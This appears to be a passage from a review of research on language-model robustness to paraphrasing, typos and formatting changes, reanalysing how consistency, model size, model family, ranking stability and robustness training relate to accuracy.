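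Mondorf and colleagues say that LPDS captures robustness more accurately than random sampling, but the two methods measure different things. An average over random versions estimates how often a model will fail if users' numbers resemble the template's, while a search estimates how badly it can fail somewhere in the template. The search result depends heavily on how long the search runs. If a model fails on one version in 1,000, even random tries would find at least one failure 98% of the time at the maximum of 3,840 versions per template. A company should care about that failure if its users might look for weak spots on purpose, but with ordinary users it should mostly care that the failure is rare.

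The reported drops are averages over every version the search tried, including the easy ones from early rounds, so they are not quite worst cases. Each model also gets its own set of hard versions, so a smaller drop may mean that the model is more robust or that the search worked less well on it.

The retained versions share the logic of the original but may not require the same calculations. At medium difficulty, the responses that Mondorf and colleagues inspected typically contained minor arithmetic errors, so the search may partly be finding numbers that are hard to calculate with. At the highest difficulty, the responses often contained serious reasoning errors. Harder numbers alone would not obviously cause these, so these cases are more interesting evidence of fragility.

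### How to check equivalence

The simplest check is whether the reference answer is still correct. Rewording or encoding a problem should leave the answer unchanged, and when the numbers change, a template can recalculate it. Mirzadeh and colleagues also read ten versions of every template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. Brittlebench checks that no needed information has been lost. These checks catch faulty questions, but they don't show that two versions are equally hard.

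Matching the solution steps comes closer to keeping the problem the same. An evaluator can count the operations in each version and match the number of digits and carries, or measure the load with something like $\gamma$ and adjust for it. Długosz and colleagues' two Python prompts take most of the arithmetic away from the model, and both removed the significant effect of large numbers. For encodings, an evaluator can similarly have the model write out the restored problem, then compare its accuracy on correctly restored problems with its accuracy on the same problems in their original form.

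Evaluators can compare the difficulty of two versions of a problem by giving both to people, without needing a theory of what makes problems hard. If people solve both equally often, a difference in difficulty is a less plausible explanation for a model failing only one. Detecting a fall in the human solve rate from 90% to 85% with 80% power would take about 680 independent answers to each version. Golikov and colleagues describe their encodings as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but did not report testing this. Even if they are right, reversing the letters of a word is a different task for a person, who sees letters, than for a model, which receives tokens. Equal human solve rates justify expecting a model to solve both versions equally often, but they don't show that the versions take the model equal work.

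Evaluators can also keep only the items that a strong model solves reliably in both forms. GPT-5.4's small losses on the encoded AIME problems are good evidence that the text was still readable, and so that unreadable questions didn't cause the weaker models' failures. But when a model scores close to 100% on both forms, its scores can't show which form is harder. The filter also removes any change that makes every model fail, including the strong one, and those failures are the most important ones for a robustness benchmark to detect.

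## Whether larger models and particular model families are more robust

On the encoded AIME problems, GPT-5.4 lost far less accuracy than the smaller open models. This gap doesn't establish that fragility will disappear as models grow, because small and large models usually differ in accuracy and training as well as size. Results are more mixed in studies that reword ordinary benchmark questions without encoding them. Larger models are steadier in some of these studies but lose more points in others, and in one the direction of the effect changes at about 15 billion parameters.

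### A negative correlation among small models

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks with four options per question: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, OpenBookQA, RACE and SciQ. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 questions, keeping the options and their order the same. They prompted each model to give only the number of the correct option and took its most probable token as its answer.

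The researchers measured strict answer consistency over the six wordings. The average over models was between 70% and 85%, depending on the benchmark. They also plotted consistency against accuracy, with one point for each model on each benchmark. The correlation was +0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 among smaller models, so the more accurate small models tended to be less consistent.

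The models that change their answers least are also wrong most often, which looks like a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Lunardi and colleagues suggest instead that weak models repeat the same answer because they barely understand the question, but they add that this doesn't explain the pattern.

The published accuracies point to a simpler explanation. Six of the small models, from BLOOM with 560 million parameters to the base version of Mistral Nemo with 12 billion, have almost identical scores on every benchmark:

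| Benchmark | Accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 22% |
| HellaSwag | 25% |
| MMLU | 23% |
| OpenBookQA | 27% |
| RACE | 22–23% |
| SciQ | 25–26% |

All six models scored 23% on almost 19,000 MMLU questions, probably because they chose one fixed option throughout. Models that always pick option 1, for example, all get the same score, which is the share of questions whose correct answer is option 1. A model guessing at random would nearly always score within one point of 25%. That the six models chose a fixed option is an inference from the accuracies, but it fits another of the researchers' results, that a few models gave a single answer to practically every question in all its wordings. The prompt may have encouraged the six models to do this, because its only example answer is 1.

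A model that always picks the same option is 100% consistent and about 24% accurate, and six such models are enough to reverse a trend. The other 19 small models have average accuracies from 30% to 79%. If their consistency rose linearly with accuracy over that range, from 67.5% to about 80%, their correlation would be +1. Adding six models with 24% accuracy and 100% consistency would change it to −0.54, close to the reported −0.51, even though no model in the example became more consistent by losing accuracy.

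None of the larger models is this weak. Each averages at least 72%, so splitting the models by size nearly splits them by accuracy too. The floor on consistency described earlier is U-shaped for right-or-wrong marks, and Lunardi and colleagues note a similar U shape in their plot. The small models fall on both sides of the U, while the large ones fall only on the right. The researchers have published their models' predictions, so anyone could test this explanation by removing the six models and recalculating the correlation.

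Another weak point is that Lunardi and colleagues did not have people check the paraphrases. They argue that the paraphrases are sound because consistency fell steadily as they added more. But extra variants can only lower strict consistency, and bad paraphrases would lower it too. Bad paraphrases are a particular worry for HellaSwag, where each question stops partway through a description and the model picks the continuation. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", and a completed sentence may no longer lead into the correct option.

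Most models scored lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU, but the average loss may be small. Average accuracy across all models was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. On the original questions, it was 58.7% with benchmarks weighted equally and 54.7% with questions weighted equally, and the paper doesn't specify which average it uses.

### How many points larger models lose

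In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lost instead of how consistent they were. They applied 15 changes in four groups. Six damaged the words or spacing, for example with typos, missing stopwords (common words such as "of") or split words. Three padded the prompt with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end. Three added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and three paraphrased the question. By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo.

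In the meaning check described earlier, the rare failures came from changes to critical words, such as a change that broke up the phrase "greater than". Three experts rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

The table shows each group's largest drop from the clean prompt, in percentage points. These are the zero-shot results of the October 2026 revision, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

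| Model | Clean accuracy | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.71% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
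| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

The Llama 3.1 results are consistent with larger models being more robust, since the 70-billion-parameter version lost half as much as the small one. The Qwen results don't fit this pattern, because the middle-sized model, Qwen 3 8B, lost the most. Almost all of its extra loss comes from quotation marks, which lowered its score by 16.47 points, compared with 1.57 for line breaks and none for spaces. Without the padding group, the average drop for the three Qwen models shrinks with size, from 3.75 to 3.35 to 2.95.

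Size helps less against damaged words. The drop they cause was 9.27 points for the smallest Qwen model and still 7.54 for the largest, and Claude lost 6.49. Romanou and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't fully solve the problem. They also cite the share of variance attributed to prompts, which was about as high for large open models as for small ones, though this share includes sampling noise.

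The scorer probably adds to the losses because it accepts only answers inside a special tag. When the prompt included solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.67% with quotation marks around the question, far below chance, most likely because many of its responses had no readable tag. Its large losses in the table may therefore come partly from not following the format instruction.

A separate analysis of Claude supports this. Romanou and colleagues excluded questions for which they could not extract an answer. Without a chain of thought, Claude scored 92.0% on clean prompts. Typos, missing stopwords and extra spaces lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points on average, compared with 5.11 points for the same changes in the main results. The two analyses may weight the benchmarks differently, so unreadable answers may not explain the whole gap. With a chain of thought, Claude's accuracy rose to 93.0%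 and the loss shrank only to 2.38 points.

### When larger models lose more

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, report the opposite relation on MMLU. They compared 23 models on the original questions and on two versions altered by Llama 3.3 70B, one with words replaced by synonyms and one with changed sentence structure, for example from active to passive. Synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.72 points on average and new sentence structures by 1.64.

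Larger models tended to lose more points when words were replaced with synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of model size and the drop. On two other tests, they tended to lose fewer. The correlation was −0.47 on SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and −0.67 on AMEGA, where it answers open questions about clinical cases. Kostić and colleagues conclude that the effect of size depends on the task.

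But much of the MMLU result follows from counting points. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, with four options each. Its accuracy is

$$A=k+\frac{1-k}{4}=0.25+0.75k .$$

If a model can answer a fraction $k$ of four-option questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, and rewording makes it guess on a fraction $f$ of those it could answer, its accuracy falls from $A$ by $0.75kf$. Dividing this drop by $A-0.25$ gives $f$. When $f$ is 17%, a model with 80% accuracy loses 9.4 points, one with 40% loses 2.6, and one that guesses every answer loses none.

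The last column of the table shows this corrected loss for three families.

| Model | Accuracy on original MMLU | Points lost to synonyms | Share of accuracy above 25% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
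| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |

In the Qwen and Llama families, the corrected loss is smaller for the large models, while in the Gemma family it hardly changes with size. Among the 15 of the study's 17 open models that score clearly above 25% on the original questions, the correlation between size and points lost is 0.73, but the correlation between size and the corrected loss is −0.74. The correction is crude, since a model may not actually guess when it loses an answer. Still, the claim that larger models are more fragile on MMLU depends entirely on measuring the loss in points.

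The synonym substitutions also changed the names of theories in the answer options, although the instructions were to keep technical terms. In an example from Kostić and colleagues, the correct answer to a question about Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and another option changes from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". A student who had learned the original names might not recognize the new ones. This probably explains part of the gap between the effects of synonyms and sentence structure on MMLU. It also means that models that know more terms can lose more accuracy.

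### Why the results on size differ

The three studies measured different things in different ways:

| | Lunardi and colleagues | Romanou and colleagues | Kostić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Strict answer consistency | Largest drop in accuracy within each group of changes | Drop in accuracy or score |
| Variants | Paraphrased questions, same options | Damaged words, padding, added text, paraphrases | Synonyms, also in the options, and new sentence structures |
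| Scorer | Most probable token | Answer inside a tag | Exact match on MMLU, text overlap on SQuAD, a language model on AMEGA |
| Size range | 0.56 to about 123 billion | 4 to 70 billion, plus two undisclosed | 0.27 to 235 billion, plus six undisclosed |
| Larger models | Less consistent below 15 billion only if they are also more accurate | Mostly lose less | Lose more points on MMLU, fewer on SQuAD and AMEGA |

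Whether larger models appear more robust depends most on the weakest models. A model that always picks the same option scores well on answer consistency, and it looks just as robust when measured by its drop in accuracy, because its accuracy can't fall much further. Romanou and colleagues did not include models this small, and in their results the larger models mostly look steadier. Lunardi and colleagues report correlations with accuracy in two size groups but not with size itself, so their result doesn't directly answer whether larger models are more robust.

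The spread between prompts has the same problem, because a model that does badly with every prompt has a small spread. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites an earlier test of the Llama 2 chat models in which the 70-billion-parameter version had a higher mean score than the 7-billion one, but also a higher standard deviation across prompts (0.156 compared with 0.133). The larger model scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and 54.86% with its best.

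Karmakar and Chatterjee found no significant correlation between model size and accuracy range, but none of the models they tested had more than 8 billion parameters. Outside reasoning benchmarks, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models scored attempts at a task from images, sensitivity to rewording tended to rise with size within each family. This result is a better reason to doubt that size always helps, at least for this kind of scoring, because low accuracy on a multiple-choice test can't explain it.

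### Whether rankings survive rewording

If rewording lowered every model's score equally, the models' ranking would stay the same. Lunardi and colleagues found that the ranking changed little when they paraphrased the questions. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, because a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of their six open models in 63% of cases.

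These results can be reconciled because one switch lowers tau more when fewer models are compared. Thirty-four models form 561 pairs, and tau is still 0.9 if 28 of those pairs switch order. Six models form only 15 pairs, so a single switch between neighbours lowers tau to 0.87. Romanou and colleagues count that switch as a changed ranking, and by the standard of Lunardi and colleagues it would look worse than 28 switches among 34 models.

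The two studies also differ in how far apart their models are in accuracy. In the larger study, average accuracies range from 24% to 87%, and no ordinary rewording will lift the worst model above the best. Many of the pairs that keep tau high are also too far apart for rewording to reverse their order. The six Brittlebench models include two pairs of neighbours within three points of each other and another only slightly farther apart. On a single benchmark with a few hundred questions, chance alone could reverse such a pair, and without repeats we can't tell how often it did.

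Averaging over the six benchmarks makes the Brittlebench rankings much more stable. In the published zero-shot averages, nine of the 15 prompt changes leave the order of the six models unchanged, and the other six each swap one pair of adjacent models. Three of those six are the paraphrases, which put Llama 3.1 70B slightly ahead of Llama 3.3 70B. On the separate benchmarks, padding disturbed the rankings most, with a rank correlation with the clean prompt of 0.63 for line breaks and 0.67 for quotation marks, compared with 0.91 for spaces around punctuation.

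Kostić and colleagues found both patterns in one study. Tau was 0.98 on MMLU after synonym replacement and 0.99 after changes to sentence structure. It was 0.93 and 0.87 on SQuAD, and 0.89 and 0.87 on AMEGA. They conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. But MMLU also had far more questions (15,858 against 1,000 on SQuAD and 135 on AMEGA), and the SQuAD scores are close together. On one of the SQuAD measures, the models in places 8 to 13 are within 1.2 points of each other, so one model's fall from eighth to twelfth place on SQuAD is a smaller change than it sounds.

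A ranking from one wording is usually adequate for judging roughly how good a model is, but it is a poor way to choose between two models a point or two apart, which many buyers have to do.

### Comparing model families

If one model family, meaning the models that one company releases under one name, were always steadier than others, companies choosing a model could do much less testing. But the Brittlebench results show how difficult it is to isolate the effect of family. Qwen 3 8B lost 6.63 points on average and Llama 3.1 8B lost 11.45. The two models are the same size, but they differ by 35 points in clean accuracy and come from different companies, years and training methods, and any of these differences could explain why Llama lost more.

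Robustness can differ more between families at one size than between sizes within a family. Romanou and colleagues also tested Phi-4-mini and Gemma 3 4B, which each have about 4 billion parameters, on three benchmarks and 12 of the changes. Phi lost 4.75 points on average, Qwen 3 4B lost 6.66 and Gemma lost 7.12. The largest Qwen model lost 5.07 on the same tests, so the small models from different families differ more than Qwen's smallest and largest models do. Most of the difference between the families comes from padding.

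The ranking of model families also changes with the task. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Qwen 3 32B lost slightly less accuracy than Llama 3.3 70B. On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen's accuracy from 65.05% to 20.47%, but Llama's only from 53.75% to 49.23%. Both models' scores without padding are suspiciously low, since the much smaller Phi-3.5-mini got 88% on the GSM8K questions used in GSM-Symbolic. The scorer may have missed many correct answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, both models fell below 2% when the spelling in the prompt was damaged, because they copied the damaged words into their code.

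Even within a family, size is rarely the only difference between models. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same number of parameters, but adding a persona lowered the newer model's score by 1.04 points and the older one's by 5.31. The two gpt-oss models were almost equally accurate on BoolQ but had very different strict consistency. According to *RoParQ* (2025), small models trained on paraphrased questions became as consistent as much larger models without that training, and sometimes more consistent. Since developers often don't disclose their training data, an evaluator could easily mistake the effect of such training for an effect of size.

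The best statistical evidence for family differences comes from a moral questionnaire. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models from six families play 100 characters and rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, asking each question ten times. Family explained 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the models' robustness scores, and they found no effect of model size. Sorting 15 models into six groups at random would explain about 36% of the variation on average, so the family effect is real.

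However, Costa and colleagues measured how much ratings varied between repeats of the same prompt, not how they changed with rewording. Their score is one divided by the average standard deviation, which turns small differences in standard deviation into large ratios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 33 times as high as the weakest models, but the standard deviations are about 0.01 and 0.3 on the six-point scale. Costa and colleagues suggest that post-training causes the family differences. This is plausible, but models in a family share much more than their post-training.

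### Gaps at the frontier

The two commercial models in Brittlebench are a weak basis for judging the most capable systems. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues treat its results as a lower bound on what it can do. Its accuracy also drops by oddly similar amounts under very different changes. It is between 73.2% and 74.8% on the clean and padded prompts, but between 68.3% and 70.4% under ten of the 15 changes, which include paraphrases, personas and an extra space around punctuation. A difference in how the researchers ran or scored the two sets of prompts could produce this pattern, and repeating the clean run would be an easy way to check.

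The most capable models in the three large studies are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. None of the studies tested the leading models in Humanity's First Exam, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Zhang and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.5, but without reasoning, and they put meaningless text in front of the questions instead of rewording them. So there is little direct evidence on how much rewording affects the accuracy of current frontier models that reason at length. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures how stable current frontier models are between repeats and between versions of a prompt, and compares OpenAI's models as far back as GPT-4. But it tests risky behaviour, so it records which choice a model makes, not whether an answer is correct.

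## Whether making a model more robust lowers its accuracy

Comparing different models can't show that making a model more robust lowers its accuracy, because models that differ in robustness usually differ in size and training too. The six small models that seem to pick the same option for every question are very consistent and rarely right, but their low accuracy didn't come from an attempt to make them consistent. To test for a trade-off, a researcher has to change one model and measure its accuracy and robustness before and after. If accuracy falls as robustness rises, that shows only that this method lowers accuracy, and another method may not.

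Which model counts as "before" also matters. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, each with 5 to 15 prompt templates. They scored responses with Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the response in the same order (here on a scale of 0 to 100). The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 1B.

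| Llama 3.2 1B | Average | Worst template | Best template | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.1 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Tuned on one template per dataset | 47.9 | 21.0 | 62.9 | 41.9 |
| Tuned on all templates, shuffled | 53.1 | 31.0 | 62.3 | 31.3 |

Training on all templates raised average accuracy and narrowed the gap compared with ordinary tuning on one template. This comparison is more useful than one with the untuned model because it isolates the effect of adding templates. The untuned model has lower accuracy and a much smaller gap, but its gap is small only because it fails with every template, mostly by not following the format.

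### Where the idea of a trade-off comes from

The idea that making a model more robust lowers its accuracy comes from image recognition. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues describe an artificial task in which one feature matches the correct label 95% of the time and many others are each weakly related to it. A classifier that combines the weak features can be almost perfect, but an attacker can reverse them all with tiny changes to the input. They prove that a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy on this task can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. A robust classifier has to rely on the one strong feature, which limits its accuracy to about 95%.

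This proof assumes an attacker who alters features that help to predict the answer. Rewording a question keeps the information that determines the answer, so a model should lose no accuracy by ignoring the change. The exception is a model that has memorised a benchmark's original wording. Making it ignore wording could lower its score on the original questions, but the lost points would have come from memorisation rather than reasoning.

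### Training on the majority answer

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained models to agree with themselves without showing them the correct answers. Their method works as follows:

1. Put a question into every available template and calculate how probable the model finds each answer option.
2. Take the most probable option under each template as a vote. If no option wins more than half the votes, skip the question.
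3. Train the model to give the winning option under every template.
4. Among the templates that voted for the winner, select the most confident ones. Train the model so that its probabilities under the other templates move towards the average of this group, and so that the group's own probabilities move closer together.

If all templates already agree confidently, step 4 only brings their probabilities closer together.

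Hejabi and colleagues used two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters and the same 11 test datasets as Sadrieh and Štefánik, training a separate copy of the model for each dataset. The tasks are classification with two to four options, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the models don't write out their reasoning. The paper reports pairwise answer consistency, and F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines how often the model is right when it chooses a label with how many of that label's items it finds.

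Accuracy and consistency rose together. Averaged over the 11 datasets, F1 rose from 47.5 to 56.5 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 43.2 to 51.1 for Llama 3.2 3B. Consistency rose from 66.9% to 78.5% for Qwen and from 60.1% to 74.3% for Llama. The standard deviation of F1 across templates fell by about 3 points for both models.

Some of the gain in consistency follows from the gain in accuracy. For a two-option task, we can estimate how much by holding the prompt share of variance at its original value and calculating the consistency expected at the new accuracy. The table shows this estimate for three tasks, using F1 as a rough approximation of accuracy.

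| Model and dataset | F1 before | F1 after | Consistency before | Consistency expected from F1 | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, COPA | 81.7 | 90.8 | 81.5% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| Qwen, StoryCloze | 85.4 | 96.3 | 85.2% | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen, WinoGrande | 54.4 | 65.0 | 68.9% | 71.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama, COPA | 68.2 | 84.4 | 77.6% | 86.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama, StoryCloze | 65.0 | 94.2 | 80.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% |
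| Llama, WinoGrande | 52.2 | 66.8 | 80.9% | 83.0% | 98.9% |

On COPA, which asks for the cause or effect of an event, and StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story, accuracy accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On WinoGrande, where the model works out which of two things a sentence refers to, consistency rose much more than accuracy can explain. Llama became almost perfectly consistent on it but still got about a third of the questions wrong.

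The reason accuracy rose is less clear. The majority vote over many templates is often better than the answer from a single template, so a model that learns to reproduce the vote should improve. Step 3 alone raised Qwen's F1 by 8.4 points and its consistency by 11.7, nearly as much as the full method did. But on HellaSwag, Qwen's F1 rose from 35.4 to 70.3 even though the majority labels had an F1 of only 37.8. Qwen must have learned something besides the labels, possibly how to handle this kind of prompt. Hejabi and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary training on correct answers, which would show how much of the gain comes from practice with the task.

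The results on new datasets also suggest that the model learns something it can apply beyond its training data. Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on one of eight datasets at a time and tested it on the ten others, which gives 80 combinations. F1 rose in 74 of them and consistency in 64, by averages of 7.6 and 7.5 points. Training on COPA, which supplied only 300 questions, produced the largest average gain in F1, 11.8 points.

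They tested unseen formats by holding out five templates each from RTE, a set of questions about whether one text implies another, and from the three parts of ANLI, a harder set of the same kind. Training on the remaining templates generally improved F1 and consistency on the held-out ones, and more training templates usually helped more. Results on one part of ANLI were slightly worse with ten training templates than with five.

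### How agreement can collapse

A model rewarded only for agreeing with itself could earn the full reward by ignoring the questions and always giving the same answer.

An earlier method, swarm distillation, comes close to such a reward. It trains the model so that its output under each template moves towards its outputs under the others. Write $q_i$ for the model's probabilities under template $i$, treated as fixed targets, and $p_j$ for its probabilities under the template in training. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\bar q$ is the average of the $K$ targets. Then

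$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,p_j)=\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p_j)+\text{a constant},$$

so every template's output moves towards the average, including the contributions of templates that mislead the model. Suppose that a model gives option A probabilities of 90%, 60% and 10% under three templates. Swarm distillation pulls all three towards 53%, which is hardly an answer at all. In Hejabi and colleagues' method, A wins the vote two to one. Step 3 pushes all three probabilities up, and step 4 pulls the third towards 75%, the average of the first two.

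The vote protects against collapse because the winning option varies between questions, so a model that gave the same answer to all of them would contradict the vote on many. Skipping questions without a majority also keeps some of the least reliable labels out of training. As another safeguard, Hejabi and colleagues keep the version of the model with the best F1 on a separate set of questions. They use correct answers to make this choice, though not in the training itself.

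In the comparison, swarm distillation did not collapse, but it did not work well. It raised Qwen's average F1 by 1.4 points and lowered its consistency by 0.4.

The vote can't help if the model already gives nearly the same answer to everything. On WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Qwen's majority labels had an F1 of 1.2, probably because the vote was almost never "yes". Training on those labels lowered F1 from 11.5 to 10.0 and raised consistency from 85% to 87%. Llama lost 5.6 points of F1 and gained 5.6 points of consistency. This trade-off is real, but it arises because the method reinforces answers that were already wrong.

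### Resolving conflicts between templates

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh, tries to improve consistency without directly rewarding agreement. The model learns from correct answers, and the method changes only how the model combines what it learns from different templates.

In ordinary training, each batch of examples produces a gradient, a list of numbers that says how to adjust each of the model's parameters. Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient for each template and found that they often conflict. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients lost about a fifth of their size. His main method, Prompt-TIES, deals with the conflicts in four steps:

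1. Put every example in a batch into all of the dataset's training templates and calculate one gradient per template.
2. In each gradient, set the smallest 20% of the entries to zero.
3. For each parameter, add up what remains across the templates to decide whether it should go up or down.
4. Average only the entries that agree with this direction, and use the result to update the model.

A second version, Prompt-DARE, drops 20% of the entries at random in step 2 and enlarges the rest to compensate. It gave similar results.

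The best control is a model that trains on the same batches but averages the gradients. Instability here is the variance in a question's score across templates, calculated only for questions the model gets right with at least one template. The datasets and their templates were all new to the models.

| Model | Score, plain average | Score, Prompt-TIES | Variance, plain average | Variance, Prompt-TIES |
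|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.4 | 50.0 | 0.119 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.7 | 54.1 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.0 | 64.3 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.1 | 55.0 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

On the two small models, the variance fell by 44% and 50% while the score fell by about half a point. This drop in score is far too small to explain the drop in variance, so accuracy and robustness moved almost independently. On new questions from the training datasets, with familiar templates, the variance also fell by about half and the scores rose slightly. The improvement in robustness therefore carried over almost fully from the training datasets to new tasks.

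The larger models benefited less. Sadrieh trained them with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and suggests that gradients for these parameters can't be combined entry by entry in the same way. Sadrieh also trained Llama 3.1 8B at a higher learning rate with Prompt-TIES than with plain averaging, which may explain some of its improvement.

It is less certain that the small models choose the same answer more often. When Sadrieh scored them by the option they gave the highest probability, instead of by their written answers, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by only 11% for Llama and 2% for Qwen. He argues that this kind of scoring hides instability that users would notice. If so, most of the benefit would be in how the models write their answers rather than in which option they rank highest. Rouge-L also gives partial marks for shared words, so the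 variance could fall because more responses earn them.

Sadrieh also looked at six COPA questions on which the answers of the model trained on shuffled templates varied most. On four of them, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer with every template, though one of those answers was wrong. But the questions were chosen because the first model was inconsistent on them, so almost any other model would look more consistent.

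The method also did little to narrow the gap between the best and worst templates. On Llama 3.2 1B, Prompt-TIES reduced the gap from 32.5 points to 29.0, mostly by lowering the best score, so it would have been little help to someone who needs every template to work well.

### Increasing the penalty for disagreement

If robustness and accuracy trade off, a researcher should be able to see it by gradually putting more weight on robustness. Sadrieh and Štefánik did something close to this when they tuned PPCL, an earlier method that trains on correct answers and adds a penalty when the model's probabilities differ between templates. For Qwen3 0.6B, they tried four weights for the penalty:

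| Weight | Average score | Best template | Worst template | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.9 | 63.9 | 34.9 | 29.0 |
| 1 | 50.9 | 63.9 | 35.9 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 63.1 | 36.7 | 26.4 |
| 100 | 35.3 | 45.2 | 11.0 | 34.2 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 narrowed the gap without lowering average accuracy. Raising it to 10 narrowed the gap a little more but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. At 100, both the gap and average accuracy got much worse, probably because the penalty outweighed the correct answers. These were short training runs on one small model, so the small differences may not hold elsewhere.

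On both Llama models, PPCL made output probabilities agree more closely than any other method did on the training tasks, but it lost this advantage on new tasks. In Sadrieh's thesis, PPCL improved both the score and the variance of Llama 3.1 8B compared with plain averaging, but made both worse for Qwen3 0.6B. These results look more like a method sometimes failing than a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

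Compared with training on one template, simply training on all of them shuffled together raised the average score and narrowed the gap for three of Sadrieh and Štefánik's four models. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose average hardly changed while its gap widened from 21 points to 26. In the thesis, a very similar experiment narrowed the same model's gap slightly. Both works test significance by resampling the test questions, which doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so a difference of a few points may be chance.

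Even the best of these methods left a large gap between the best and worst templates, which Sadrieh and Štefánik put at 40–57% of performance after training.

### Formatting changes on 52 tasks

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of making models more robust, on eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and 52 tasks from Natural Instructions, a large collection of tasks with written instructions. Some of the methods fine-tune the model, while others use examples in the prompt. Every method is tested on the same models and tasks, so their gains can be compared directly. The paper also tests whether each method still works when the data changes.

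According to Sadrieh and Štefánik, this comparison covers local changes, such as different separators, and focuses on methods that do not update the model's parameters. Separators contain no information about the answer, so any loss of accuracy here would be a side effect of the method.

A study's choice of tasks can also affect whether accuracy and robustness seem to rise together. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses the same task selection but keeps only tasks on which formatting changes lower accuracy by more than 1% and the model scores at least 70% with clean prompts. On these tasks, undoing the harm from formatting changes raises accuracy on the changed prompts by definition, so only a drop in accuracy on the clean prompts would reveal a trade-off.

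### Changes that leave the model alone

Adding solved examples to the prompt is the simplest change that requires no training. Sadrieh and Štefánik gave the untuned models four examples in the same template as the question. Qwen3 8B's average score rose from 43.4 to 66.0, and its gap between templates narrowed from 44.9 points to 30.0, with the worst template gaining more than twice as much as the best. Its accuracy and robustness rose together, probably in large part because the examples show the model what form the answer should take. The other three models also scored higher, but their gaps widened. Without examples, even their best templates had scored only 9 to 22 points, so their gaps could not have been large.

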